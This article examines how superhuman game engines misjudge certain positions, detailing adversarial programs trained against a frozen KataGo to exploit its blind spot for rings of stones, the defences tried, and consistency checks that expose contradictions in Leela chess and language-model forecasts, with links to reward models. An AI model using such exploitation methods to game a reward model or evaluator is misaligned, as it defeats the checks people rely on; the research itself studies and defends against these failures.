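# Blind spots of superhuman game engines and whether other learned evaluators share them

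## Learned evaluators, their errors, and what it means for an error to transfer

A learned evaluator is a trained model that gives a score, a value or a probability to a position, an answer, a design or a case. The strongest chess and Go programs contain one. Outside games, chemists use learned evaluators to choose which molecules to make, AI developers use them to train chatbots, and some courts and clinics consult them about defendants and patients.

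The game programs play far better than any human and still misjudge some positions badly. Some of these misjudgments follow a pattern, and an opponent who knows the pattern can use it to win. It is much less clear whether evaluators outside games err in the same way and, if so, for the same reasons. Most of them are not superhuman, and many judge things for which nobody can look up the right answer.

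### What evaluators learn from, and when the truth becomes known

A value network is the part of a game engine that estimates who will win from a given position. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, has one, and so does the open-source chess engine Leela Chess Zero (Leela). Both learn from self-play, which means playing games against themselves. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023), one output of KataGo's neural network, the policy, learns to imitate the moves that a longer look-ahead selects, and another, the value, learns to predict whether the player wins the game.

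The end of each game supplies the answer without human labour. But that answer is who won between two copies of the same program, while the truth about a position is who wins when both sides play perfectly. If neither copy finds a winning capture, the game ends as though the capture did not exist, and the network learns from that result. Perfect play is known only for small parts of these games. For chess, programmers have computed exact solutions to endgames with up to seven pieces. For Go, *Analysing KataGo* (Husna, 2024) tested the program against an exact solver in matches that began from endgame positions.

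A reward model scores answers, usually a chatbot's. People pick the better of two answers to the same request, and the model learns to give each answer a score r so that the difference between the two scores predicts the choice. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer a to answer b is 1/(1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))). Developers then train a second model to produce answers that score highly. Someone can check whether a sum is right or a program works, but no later event shows how good an essay or a piece of personal advice is, and collecting more comparisons only improves the estimate of what people prefer.

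A forecasting model assigns probabilities to future events. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025) explains how to train one on past events. A language model's knowledge stops at a certain date, so trainers can have it predict later events whose outcomes they already know. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* describes a model trained this way on about 10,000 questions dated between August 2024 and December 2025.

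Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) point out in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* that forecasters learn the outcome when a question resolves, but never the true probability. If a model gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been good. We can only tell over many questions, for instance by using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Yuan and colleagues judge the best forecasting systems competitive with expert human forecasters, whereas KataGo is far stronger than human players.

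### Superhuman on average, wrong on single inputs

A superhuman system is better on average than the best humans at the whole task. KataGo still qualifies, even though it lost a match in July 2026 to Shin Jinseo, the world's leading player. Shin won two of the three games, but he started each with a two-stone handicap in his favor. In *go lives*, Lantz interviewed the Go teacher Nate Morse about the match. Morse put the handicap at about 18 points and said that another program, FineArt, wins roughly nine in ten casual games against professionals with the same handicap.

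Playing strength is an average over many games, so a strong engine can still make bad errors in rare positions. Misjudging a kind of position that arises once in ten thousand games hardly changes how many games the engine wins. Training has a similar bias, because it reduces the network's average error over the positions in its training games, and rare kinds of position contribute little to that average.

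Chess endgames with few pieces have exact solutions, so an engine's mistakes in them can be counted directly. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) tested Leela on endgames with three and four pieces, counting as a mistake any move that turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. With king and queen against king and rook, the policy network alone made 4,011 mistakes in about 1.58 million positions, or one in 394. It erred more often in the rarer kinds of position. Only 3.4% of the positions were draws, and the network made mistakes in 2% of them, compared with 0.15% of the wins. It also made more mistakes at distances from checkmate that few positions shared. Haque and colleagues counted positions in the endgame tables, not in Leela's training games, so the link between rarity in training and error is only a plausible inference.

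In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) come closer to identifying a mechanism. They read out which move Leela's policy network favoured at each successive layer, and found many puzzles where a middle layer ranked the correct move first but the final output did not. Of these lost solutions, 57% involved a sacrifice (giving up material for a later gain), compared with 26% of the puzzles the network solved. When it lost the solution, the network mostly chose a quiet move instead. The researchers then ran the search that generates Leela's training targets on a larger set of such puzzles, and it put 93% of its weight on the correct move. Training on these positions would therefore have pushed the network towards the solution, but most likely it was never trained on them. The researchers suggest that a preference for safe moves, which is sensible in ordinary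 games, carries over to the rare positions where it is wrong.

Search, or looking ahead through possible moves, corrects many of these mistakes. Leela and KataGo both use Monte Carlo tree search. The policy network gives each legal move a starting probability. Each simulation follows a promising line to a position the program has not yet examined. The value network evaluates that position, and the program adds the result to a running average for every move along the line. At each step of the next simulation, the program chooses the move with the highest sum of average value and a bonus, which is larger for moves with a high starting probability and few visits. After the last simulation, it plays the move it has visited most. With 400 simulations per move, Leela's 4,011 mistakes fell to 46.

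Two positions from Haque and colleagues show when this works. In one, the policy network slightly preferred a queen move that only draws (10.7% against 9.7% for the winning move), but the value network rated the position after the winning move far higher (0.348 against 0.007), and the search switched to that move after a few simulations. In the other, the value network wrongly rated a drawing king move (0.146) above a winning pawn move (0.105). The search chose the drawing move at every budget up to 1,600 simulations and settled on the winning move only from about 2,700, once the tree was deep enough to confirm the win.

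Search helps when the value network judges positions further down the tree better than the one at the top. If it misjudges the later positions in the same way, averaging their values carries the error back to the top. That may be part of why a program too weak to beat human amateurs can defeat KataGo more often than not, even when KataGo searches ten million positions per move. Outside games, there is often no equivalent to this kind of search. A forecasting model, for example, can gather more news and reason for longer, but it cannot simulate the future under known rules.

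### Noise, inconsistency, blind spots and exploitability

If a language model answers the same question with 42% on one run and 47% on the next, the difference is random noise, and averaging over many runs shrinks it. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) measured how much this noise contributed to the contradictions it had found in forecasts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The test asked the models the same question four times instead of asking four differently worded versions. Randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the large discrepancies.

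An inconsistency is a set of two or more outputs that cannot all be right. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a candidate who might win an election by at least 1% of the vote, or by at least 5%. If a model gives the first event a probability of 30% and the second 40%, we can tell before the election that these estimates are inconsistent. Chess engines are similarly inconsistent when they give a position and its mirror image different values.

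A blind spot is a class of inputs with a common feature on which an evaluator is repeatedly and confidently wrong. For example, an image classifier that recognises cows in meadows has a blind spot if it labels nearly every cow on a beach, with 99% confidence, as something else. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) requires the images in a blind spot to share a human-understandable concept and the model to do significantly worse on them. A random sample of the model's errors may not meet that test. The definition also includes confidence because users already know to distrust an output near 50%. Leela's drawn queen-against-rook endings share a feature and have an elevated error rate, but they don't meet this definition because the network still gets 98 in 100 of them right.

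Exploitability is how much an opponent or optimiser gains by searching for a system's errors. In a two-player game, it is exactly the expected payoff of the best possible reply to a player, minus the payoff that perfect play by both sides would give. If a player plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter each, for a stake of 1, the best reply is always paper. It wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and ties the rest, for an average gain of 0.25. Perfect play by both sides averages 0, so the exploitability is 0.25. Go has around 10^172 possible states and nobody can compute the best reply, so Wang and colleagues treat a winning attack as a lower bound on exploitability.

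An error can have some of these properties without the others. The cow classifier is perfectly consistent if it mislabels every photograph of the same beach cow in the same way, but its blind spot does no harm on a farm without a beach. The blind spot becomes exploitable once a person or an optimising program can choose the pictures.

### Catching an error without knowing the answer

Inconsistencies have a practical advantage over the other failures, which is that a tester can prove one without knowing the truth. Fluri and colleagues give the general form. Let f be the evaluator, x₁, x₂, … some inputs, and y₁, y₂, … the unknown true answers. The tester picks a relation P between inputs and a relation Q between answers such that, whenever the inputs satisfy P, the true answers must satisfy Q. The evaluator is consistent with respect to P and Q if, for all inputs,

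P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

If the inputs satisfy P but the outputs violate Q, at least one output is wrong, because the true answers satisfy Q.

Their example is the 2026 football World Cup. Let x₁ be "Argentina wins the cup" and x₂ "Argentina survives the group stage". P is the relation that the first event implies the second, which holds because a team knocked out in the groups cannot win. Q is then y₁ ≤ y₂: winning the cup cannot be likelier than surviving the groups. Say a model answers 50% and 40%. That violates Q, and the size of the violation also puts a floor under the error. Write p₁ and p₂ for the model's probabilities and t₁ and t₂ for the true ones. Then

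p₁ − p₂ = (p₁ − t₁) + (t₁ − t₂) + (t₂ − p₂).

The middle term is zero or negative, so the two errors must add up to at least 10 percentage points. At least one of the forecasts is therefore off by 5 points or more, but the check doesn't show which.

Argentina reached the final and lost 1-0 to Spain on 19 July 2026, according to PBS News' *PHOTOS* (2026), so the first event did not happen and the second did. The contradiction would have been visible in 2023, but even the result does not settle how the error was divided, because one tournament is not enough to determine the true probabilities.

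Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. They use it when a program's correct output is hard to determine, which they call the test oracle problem. For example, a programmer who doesn't know the sine of 1.3 can still test that a sine function returns the same value for 1.3 and π − 1.3.

Passing such a test does not prove correctness. *Bug or not Bug?* (2023), a paper on metamorphic testing, makes this point about ordinary software, and Fluri and colleagues make it about learned models. A forecaster who gave Argentina a 100% chance of surviving the groups and a 100% chance of winning the cup would have passed the check and been wrong about the cup. Which errors a test can catch also depends on the relations it checks. A model that answers 50% to everything satisfies both the World Cup rule and the rule that an event and its opposite add up to 100%. It fails only when a tester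 asks about three or more exclusive outcomes. For example, its answers for a win by Argentina, by Spain and by anybody else add up to 150%. One counterexample is enough to establish an inconsistency, but proving that none exists is computationally intractable for many properties.

### Three senses of transfer

When people say that an error in one system "transfers" to another, they may mean that the same input fools both. This is transfer of an input, which can be a single position or a whole strategy. Wang and colleagues tested for it by playing an attacker trained only against KataGo, without further training, against two other superhuman Go programs. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but remarkable for a player that loses to amateurs. The test requires both systems to accept the same inputs, so it can't be used to compare a Go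 program with a model that advises on bail.

A method transfers when the same way of searching for errors finds different errors in a second system. This can happen even when an input does not transfer. Wang and colleagues patched the flaw that their first attack on KataGo had used, and the attack then lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. They repeated the training procedure and got a new attack that used a different flaw. A method can also transfer between fields. Fluri and colleagues applied theirs to chess engines, language models' forecasts and a language model's bail decisions, and found contradictions in all three.

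A cause transfers when the same feature of training, architecture or task produces the errors in both systems. This kind of transfer is the hardest to show, but it is the one that would let researchers predict from errors in Go where a reward model or a medical model will fail.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the next. A strategy that beats both KataGo and Leela Zero shows that the two share an error, but not whether a new search against Leela Zero would find other errors, or would still find any after a patch. A method that finds errors in nearly every evaluator is useful for testing, but its breadth makes it a poor guide to what causes them. Fluri and colleagues also found contradictions in a version of the chess engine Stockfish that judges positions by features human experts wrote by hand. That version used no neural network to judge positions, so network training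 cannot be the cause common to all the contradictions.

An input that transfers is somewhat better evidence about causes, but it is still ambiguous. Two programs may fail on the same position because they were trained alike, or because the position is hard for anyone who cannot look far enough ahead. Wang and colleagues note that a human would avoid KataGo's mistake, which counts against difficulty as the explanation. But the Go programs in question all resemble each other in self-play, network design and search method, so we still cannot separate these as possible causes.

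To separate the possible causes of an error, someone has to change one feature and see whether the errors go away. Sandmann and colleagues did this in Leela by altering the network's internal activations to reduce the weight it gave to the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7% of the held-out puzzles whose solutions it had previously lost. This is causal evidence, but only for one network. Showing that two evaluators share a cause would require a matching intervention in both, with a matching effect. They could share a cause even if no input or search method carried over between them. The claim could also be false for all evaluators outside board games. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

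## Go: a weak player that reliably beats KataGo

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. A group with only one liberty left is in atari, which means the opponent can capture it on the next move. Players may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. The player who holds more of the board wins, counting both stones and the empty points they surround.

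Wang and colleagues trained a program that beats KataGo, although it otherwise plays Go like a beginner. It wins because KataGo badly misjudges groups of stones that form a ring. Most groups branch like a tree, but occasionally one loops round and joins up with itself, enclosing enemy stones. The rules treat a ring like any other group, so it dies when it runs out of liberties.

### How KataGo chooses a move

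KataGo's tree search combines the policy and value outputs of a single neural network. The network also makes other predictions, such as which player will end up owning each point. These play no part in choosing moves, but they give the network more to learn from each game. KataGo's developer, David Wu, also gives the network some facts computed by ordinary code, including liberty counts, because Go programs sometimes failed to detect that a very large group was about to run out of liberties.

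KataGo gets stronger as it examines more positions per move, which are called visits. Wang and colleagues attacked a network from June 2022. They estimated that it plays like a weak professional without search and is superhuman beyond 128 visits. At 512 visits, they put its rating more than 600 points above the top-ranked human's, a gap that predicts about 97 wins in 100 games.

### Training against a frozen victim

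KataGo learned by playing itself. Wang and colleagues instead trained a new program, the adversary, against a fixed copy of KataGo, the victim. Developers train chatbots against a fixed reward model in much the same way. The adversary could run the victim's network on any position and read the output, but it had no access to the weights. It trained only on positions where it was the adversary's turn, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it.

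The adversary also needed a different kind of search. When KataGo looks ahead, it assumes that the opponent chooses moves the way KataGo does. An adversary that assumed its opponent played like itself would miss the errors it is supposed to provoke. So wherever the victim is to move in the search tree, the adversary runs the victim's policy network and draws a move according to the probabilities it gives. At its own turns, it chooses as an ordinary search does, by average value plus a bonus. It follows the move c with the highest value of

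V(c) + α · π(c) · √(S − 1) / (1 + S(c)).

Here V(c) is the average value of the positions examined after c, and π(c) is the probability the adversary's own policy gives to c. S is the number of positions examined so far from the current position, S(c) is the number examined after c, and α sets how much the search explores. The counts and averages leave out positions where it is the victim's turn, unless the game has ended there.

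Suppose a move sets a trap that only one reply escapes, and the victim's policy gives that reply a probability of 2%. An ordinary search would find the reply and discard the move, but the adversary's search finds that the move wins about 98% of the time.

Sampling the victim's moves from its policy treats the victim as if it played without search. A more exact version runs the victim's full search at each of the victim's turns, but this multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits. Wang and colleagues mostly used the faster version, with 600 visits per move for the adversary.

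The adversary's network was much smaller than the victim's (6 blocks against 40) and started from random weights. If it had played a strong engine from the start, it would have lost nearly every game and had few wins to learn from. The researchers therefore used a curriculum. The adversary first played an early snapshot of KataGo without search and moved on to a later snapshot whenever it won more than half its games. After eleven snapshots it had reached the June 2022 network. It then played that network with search, at 2 visits, then 4, and so on up to 131,072. At this stage it moved on when it won three-quarters of its games.

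The first adversary they trained used 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early. In 250 of these games, KataGo's network predicted after its last move that it would win by 135 points on average, when it was one move from losing by 86. The adversary had left stones scattered through KataGo's territory. Human players would agree that those stones were dead and remove them, but under the computer rules that KataGo was trained on, the territory around them did not count. Wang and colleagues patched this flaw by letting KataGo pass only when passing could not change the result. They then trained an adversary that attacked rings of stones, which they called the cyclic adversary.

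### A beginner that beats a superhuman program

The cyclic adversary won 973 of 1,000 games against KataGo's unpatched June 2022 network with 4,096 visits per move. It won 82% of 50 games when KataGo had a million visits per move, and 72% of another 50 at ten million, a search that takes over an hour per move on high-end home hardware. With only 50 games, the true win rate at ten million visits could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

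Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one V100 graphics processor running for a day), about 14% of the compute Wang and colleagues estimated for training KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) gives a higher estimate for KataGo, which lowers the share to about 10%. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with roughly half the compute, won 94% of games at 4,096 visits.

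The adversary beats KataGo only because of KataGo's particular errors, and is otherwise a weak player. A member of the research team who was a novice at Go beat it. When the team put it on a public Go server for a month, it played over 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, which is a beginner's level.

Timbers and colleagues had developed a similar method, approximate best response, and used it on a private copy of AlphaZero, the program whose design KataGo follows. According to Wang and colleagues, the attack won 90% of games against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 visits. This copy was less clearly superhuman than KataGo. Wang and colleagues compared it with programs of known strength and got estimates ranging from the human top 300 to slightly better than any human.

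### How the ring gets captured

A Go expert on the team analysed a typical game, in which KataGo had 1,600 visits per move. The adversary played poorly from the start, and KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. On move 20, in one quarter of the board, the adversary began a small group that looked dead by normal standards, and KataGo surrounded it. From move 74, the adversary slowly surrounded KataGo's stones, which by then formed a ring around the group. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with simple moves that someone a few months into learning Go might find. It played elsewhere and lost both the ring and the game.

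In games like this, the victim's value estimate typically stays above 99% for most of the game and then collapses, often only one move before the capture, when it is usually too late to save the game. In 25 of the adversary's wins against KataGo with ten million visits, the last chance to save the game came on average 8.4 moves before the ring could be captured. The adversary's value estimates changed more slowly and were less confident.

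More search helps KataGo up to a point. The expert picked ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had made the losing mistake against an earlier version of the adversary. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them. In those games, KataGo's last chance to avoid the capture had come an average of 6.4 moves before it. The final adversary had trained against victims that searched more, and it set deeper traps. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move and reran the search with a billion visits. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five, probably because the value network repeats its error at the positions inside the trap.

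To test whether KataGo misjudges the ring itself or these positions are simply difficult, Wang and colleagues compared pairs of nearly identical positions. Changing the colour of a single stone broke the ring, but left the best move and the safety of every group the same and changed the score by at most a point. Many KataGo networks evaluated the two positions very differently. Inside the network, the difference was clearest in two or three channels of layer 26, and later training on ring positions changed the same channels. The researchers did not alter these channels to see whether the error went away, the way Sandmann and colleagues did with the chess engine Leela, so the error may start elsewhere and only show up in layer 26.

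### Other engines and human attackers

The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. It was at a disadvantage in these games because its search still used KataGo's network to predict the opponent's replies. The low win rates could therefore mean that the other programs judge rings better than KataGo does, or only that they make different moves before a ring forms.

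Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. He first places a small group of stones for the program to surround. He then surrounds the program's ring of stones and blocks its ways out before threatening it directly. Meanwhile, he has to secure enough of the rest of the board that capturing the ring will decide the game.

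He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that was then the strongest program on the server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they had 100,000 visits per move. By the time Wang and colleagues published in 2023, other people had used the attack by hand against ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt. So engines from several developers share the blind spot, and a person can exploit it without reproducing an exact sequence of moves.

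### First defence: training on prepared positions

In December 2022 Wu began training KataGo against the attack. He hand-picked ring positions from the adversary's games and added variants in which the same group had different numbers of liberties. About 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games then started from these positions. He later added positions that players had found online, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

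This stopped the original adversary, which by May 2023 won none of 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo had only 32 visits. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the newer networks, it won 47% of 400 games with KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still captured rings, but at the side of the board instead of the corner. The extra training also lowered its win rate against the 2022 network from 97% to 56%.

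Tseng and colleagues then trained a new cyclic adversary that won most of its games against KataGo's December 2023 network. In February 2024, Wu added positions from those games to KataGo's training data, and by May the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. The researchers then trained another adversary, which builds larger, oblong rings, and it won three games in four against the May 2024 network. Training it took 293 GPU-days, under 1% of the compute they estimate KataGo's training had used by then.

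Rings rarely appeared in KataGo's self-play before 2022, but later results weaken the case that rarity alone explains the error. After more than a year of training on rings, KataGo could handle the variants it had trained on but had not learned the general rule, which human players pick up easily. Ring positions were still a tiny share of its games, however, so it is unclear whether many more of them would have been enough.

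### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack on the December 2023 network that does not involve rings. To encourage variety, they started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet settled on capturing rings. The new adversary sets up a position in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and then needs to capture one back. Go forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board, as this recapture would, so KataGo cannot make it and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network has an input that marks moves this rule forbids.

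The gift adversary won 91% of games when KataGo had 512 visits, but its win rate fell steeply beyond 1,024 visits. Pelrine could carry out the attack by hand when KataGo had one visit, but not when it had 256 or 512. He suggests that the attack works only if the victim searches the area enough to choose the gift but not enough to find the adversary's answer, which comes only a few moves later. In a ring attack, the capture can come many moves after the mistake, so modest extra search is less likely to reach it.

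The gift attack also shows that when an attack fails to transfer to another network, that network may still have the flaw. The adversary did not win a single game against the older June 2022 network, even when that network had only 4 visits. But when Wu ran older KataGo networks on positions from the gift games, they also misjudged those positions. The adversary had probably become so specialised in steering one opponent that it could not bring about the position against another.

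### Second defence: nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's prepared positions depended on his own choices. Tseng and colleagues tried to generate new attacks automatically. Starting from the June 2022 network, they trained the victim until it could beat the current adversary, then trained the adversary until it could beat the improved victim, and repeated this for nine rounds. The victim played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest in ordinary self-play, to preserve its general strength. The final victim remained clearly superhuman but was slightly weaker than the original network, which won 66% of their games at 4,096 visits.

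Each round of defence worked against the attack it targeted. With 256 visits, the victim soon won over 95% of its games against the adversary it had trained on, and it still beat the adversaries from earlier rounds. Defence also took much less compute than attack, with all nine rounds of defence using 282 GPU-days in total, compared with 5,114 for the attacks.

The ninth adversary nevertheless won 59% of its games against the final victim at 4,096 visits. All nine adversaries captured rings, and they differed mainly in where the ring was, how large it was, and what was inside it. For example, one built a very large group inside the ring, while the last tended to form a small diamond. Pelrine found that these differences hardly affect how hard the attack is for a human to stop. In each case, the defender can capture the stones inside first.

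The researchers also trained two adversaries that had never played the intermediate victims, and both found ring attacks of their own. One left many of its stones in atari around a long, thin ring. It won 81% of games against the final victim with 512 visits, after training with 5% of the compute used for that victim.

The ninth adversary also won 36% of its games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's December 2023 network, which it had never trained against. Wu's prepared positions and the nine rounds therefore left some of the same weakness. Although nearly a fifth of the victim's games were against ring attacks, it had not learned a rule that covered the next variant. This weakens the idea that KataGo only needed more games with rings. However, all nine adversaries descended from a single attack, so the many rings the victim practised against were built in a narrow range of ways.

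### Third defence: a transformer

KataGo's networks up to 2024 were convolutional. Each layer of a convolutional network updates every point on the board mainly from nearby points, so information needs many layers to cross the board. Wu suggested that the network learns to count liberties by passing information along a group from stone to stone. If the group forms a ring, the information would return to where it started, and the network would count the same liberties again and judge the group much safer than it was.

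A transformer does not have this restriction, because every part of the board can exchange information with every other part in each layer. If the convolutional design caused the error, a Go program built on a transformer should not make it. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer from scratch, only on games against itself. They estimated that it matches the best humans at about 32,000 visits per move. It won two of three games against professionals.

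The original adversary, which had trained only against convolutional networks, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer with 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, it won 78% of games even when the transformer had 65,536 visits. The difference understates how much the extra training helped, because the transformer searched more in the second test. The extra training took 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for the transformer itself. But Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand at 65,536 visits, and found this attack the easiest of the newer ones to carry out.

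The researchers repeated the one-stone test on an 11-by-11 board. In a position that Black was winning, the transformer with 512 visits gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. On a board that small, the error is hard to explain as a failure to connect distant points.

This rules out convolution as a necessary cause, though the design may still affect how severe the problem is. Tseng and colleagues trained a small convolutional network in the same way as the transformer, and it became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformer did. *ResTNet* (2024) describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On positions from 24 of the adversary's games, this network reduced the average probability of falling for the attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. But the test used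 a fixed attack, and other networks had passed such tests before losing to a retrained adversary.

Both networks that Tseng and colleagues trained from scratch became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they grew stronger. An observation by Wang and colleagues may help explain this. When an early, weak KataGo network was far ahead, it made many unnecessary defensive moves, and some of them happened to save the group under attack. Stronger networks make fewer such moves, so they rely more on judging correctly whether a group is in danger.

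With convolution ruled out, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining cause. A program that only plays an equal with the same habits may never meet an opponent that exploits its misjudgment of rings. This explanation is plausible, but they reached it by elimination, and the transformer program shared more than self-play with the other vulnerable programs. It also used KataGo's input features, output layers and tree search. The researchers mention deep learning in general as another possible cause. Testing the self-play explanation would require training an equally strong program without ordinary self-play, for instance against a varied population of opponents, and then attacking it in the same way.

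### Do the later attacks survive more search?

Many of the later attacks win much less often when the victim searches more. The table shows the adversaries' win rates measured by Wang and colleagues and by Tseng and colleagues, along with the victim's visits per move.

| Victim | Adversary | Wins with less search | Wins with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | original cyclic | 97% at 4,096 | 72% at 10 million |
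| KataGo, May 2023 | retrained cyclic | 47% at 4,096 | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | retrained cyclic | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | large-ring cyclic | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine-round victim, January 2024 | ninth adversary | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 |
| Nine-round victim, January 2024 | cyclic, many stones in atari | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 |
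| Nine-round victim, January 2024 | cyclic, passes at the start | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 |

The defences helped. No reported attack on a defended KataGo network holds up as well under search as the first attack did on the 2022 network. But these networks are superhuman well below 512 visits, so an attack that works at 512 visits but fails at 4,096 still beats a program stronger than any human. Part of the decline in the attacks' success with more search is expected, since any engine plays better when it searches more. As a baseline, Tseng and colleagues measured how quickly each victim improves with search against a copy of itself that has a fixed amount of search. The victims needed more search to start winning against the strongest adversaries than against their own copies.

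A failed attack is poor evidence of how secure a victim is. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days and then abruptly found a strategy that worked against heavy search. With longer training, the two attacks that faded on the nine-round victim might have improved in the same way or stayed stuck. Either way, the ninth adversary's results show that some attack could beat this victim at high search.

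A reader of *Beyond the Board*, a 2024 summary of this work by the research institute FAR.AI, suggested that some of the newer attacks might exploit a different weakness by delaying the capture until it is too many moves ahead for the program to see. KataGo's developer replied that the attack with many stones in atari and the attack on the transformer both still target rings, and advised against reading much into which variant an adversary finds. The two explanations are compatible, because the ring causes the network to misjudge the position and the distance to the capture keeps search from correcting the error.

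### KataGo since 2024

The newest KataGo network in these experiments dates from May 2024. Tseng and colleagues did not test the larger and stronger networks that KataGo began releasing that month, and in 2026 KataGo moved to transformers. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement from a company that sells game analysis, reports significantly stronger analysis at about the same speed, with "fewer misreads in complicated fights". It reports no games against an adversary. The 2024 transformer's 78% loss rate is a reason not to assume that the new design has removed the blind spot, but it is not a good estimate for the 2026 networks, because the 2024 program was much weaker than KataGo and had no training on prepared ring positions.

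## Chess: engines and language models that give one position two values

Wang and colleagues needed 2,223 GPU-days to train the program that beats KataGo. Fluri and colleagues found errors in a superhuman chess engine with 73.5 GPU-days (on faster processors), because they did not have to train an opponent. They gave the engine pairs of positions that must have the same value and looked for pairs that it evaluated differently. Their result shows less than Wang and colleagues' does, because a contradiction doesn't give anyone a way to win a game.

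### Pairs of positions that must have the same value

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela, an engine that scores a position from −1 (the player to move loses) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (the player to move wins). They ran four checks, each based on a rule that a chess novice can verify.

One check uses forced moves. Sometimes a player has only one legal move, for example when the king is in check and can escape to a single square. Playing that move cannot change who is winning, so the value should be the same before and after it. (Leela scores from the point of view of whoever is to move, so the sign should flip and the size should stay the same.)

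Another check is to rotate or reflect the board. A chessboard normally has a fixed orientation because pawns only move forwards and castling requires the king and rook to stand on their original squares. In a position without pawns or castling rights, we can rotate the board by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, or reflect it across the middle or a diagonal, and every legal move in the old position will have exactly one counterpart in the new one. Perfect play must then lead to the same result.

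The rules treat the colours alike, so if White and Black exchange setups and the turn passes to the other colour, the player to move has the same prospects as before. This holds in nearly every position, including those with pawns.

The last check compares the engine's evaluations before and after its recommended move. An evaluation should assume the best play by both sides, so the best move should leave it almost unchanged. Some change is expected because each move removes some uncertainty. Fluri and colleagues put this change at around 1/N when N half-moves remain (a half-move is one player's turn), and they do not count changes that small as failures. A large change means that the first evaluation was wrong, the second was wrong, or the move was not the best one.

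### How often Leela contradicts itself

For three of the checks, Fluri and colleagues used 400,000 middle-game positions from master games. Positions without pawns are rare in such games, so for rotations and reflections they generated 200,000 random pawnless positions with the same four pieces on each side. For each of these, they recorded the largest difference in evaluation among the transformed versions. Leela searched 400 nodes (positions) per evaluation, which is enough for superhuman play. The table shows how often its two evaluations differed by more than a given amount.

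| Check | Positions | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 | More than 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations and reflections | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Swapped sides | 400,000 | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

A difference of 0.5 is large, equal to the gap between a certain draw and an even chance of winning or drawing. Leela made about 180 errors of this size on the 200,000 pawnless positions. In some of the worst cases, rotating or reflecting the board changed the player's estimated chance of winning by as much as 69 percentage points. In a position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it gave Black no chance, because the move lets White force checkmate.

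Leela almost never failed when the sides were swapped, probably because programs of its type generally give the network the board from the point of view of the player to move. A position and its colour-swapped version therefore produce nearly the same input. A rotated board produces a different input, so the network has to learn that symmetry from its games, which rarely include pawnless positions with many pieces.

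These failures are inconsistencies, but nobody has shown that they are blind spots. Fluri and colleagues do not identify a feature that the failing positions share. Their checks would also miss much of what went wrong in Go. A ring of stones is still a ring after a reflection, so a program that misjudges every ring the same way would pass the reflection check. The recommended-move check could catch the swing in KataGo's evaluation from near-certain victory to defeat, but often only one move before the capture.

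### More search and guided search

Fluri and colleagues repeated the recommended-move check with different amounts of search. When Leela searched a single node, which amounts to no search, its evaluation changed by more than 0.5 in 3.2% of positions. This fell to 0.07% with 100 nodes and 0.03% with 400. Going from 400 to 3,200 nodes cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on how large a difference counts as a failure, so each doubling of the search removed roughly a third to a half of the remaining failures. There was no sign that failures would stop altogether at some amount of search.

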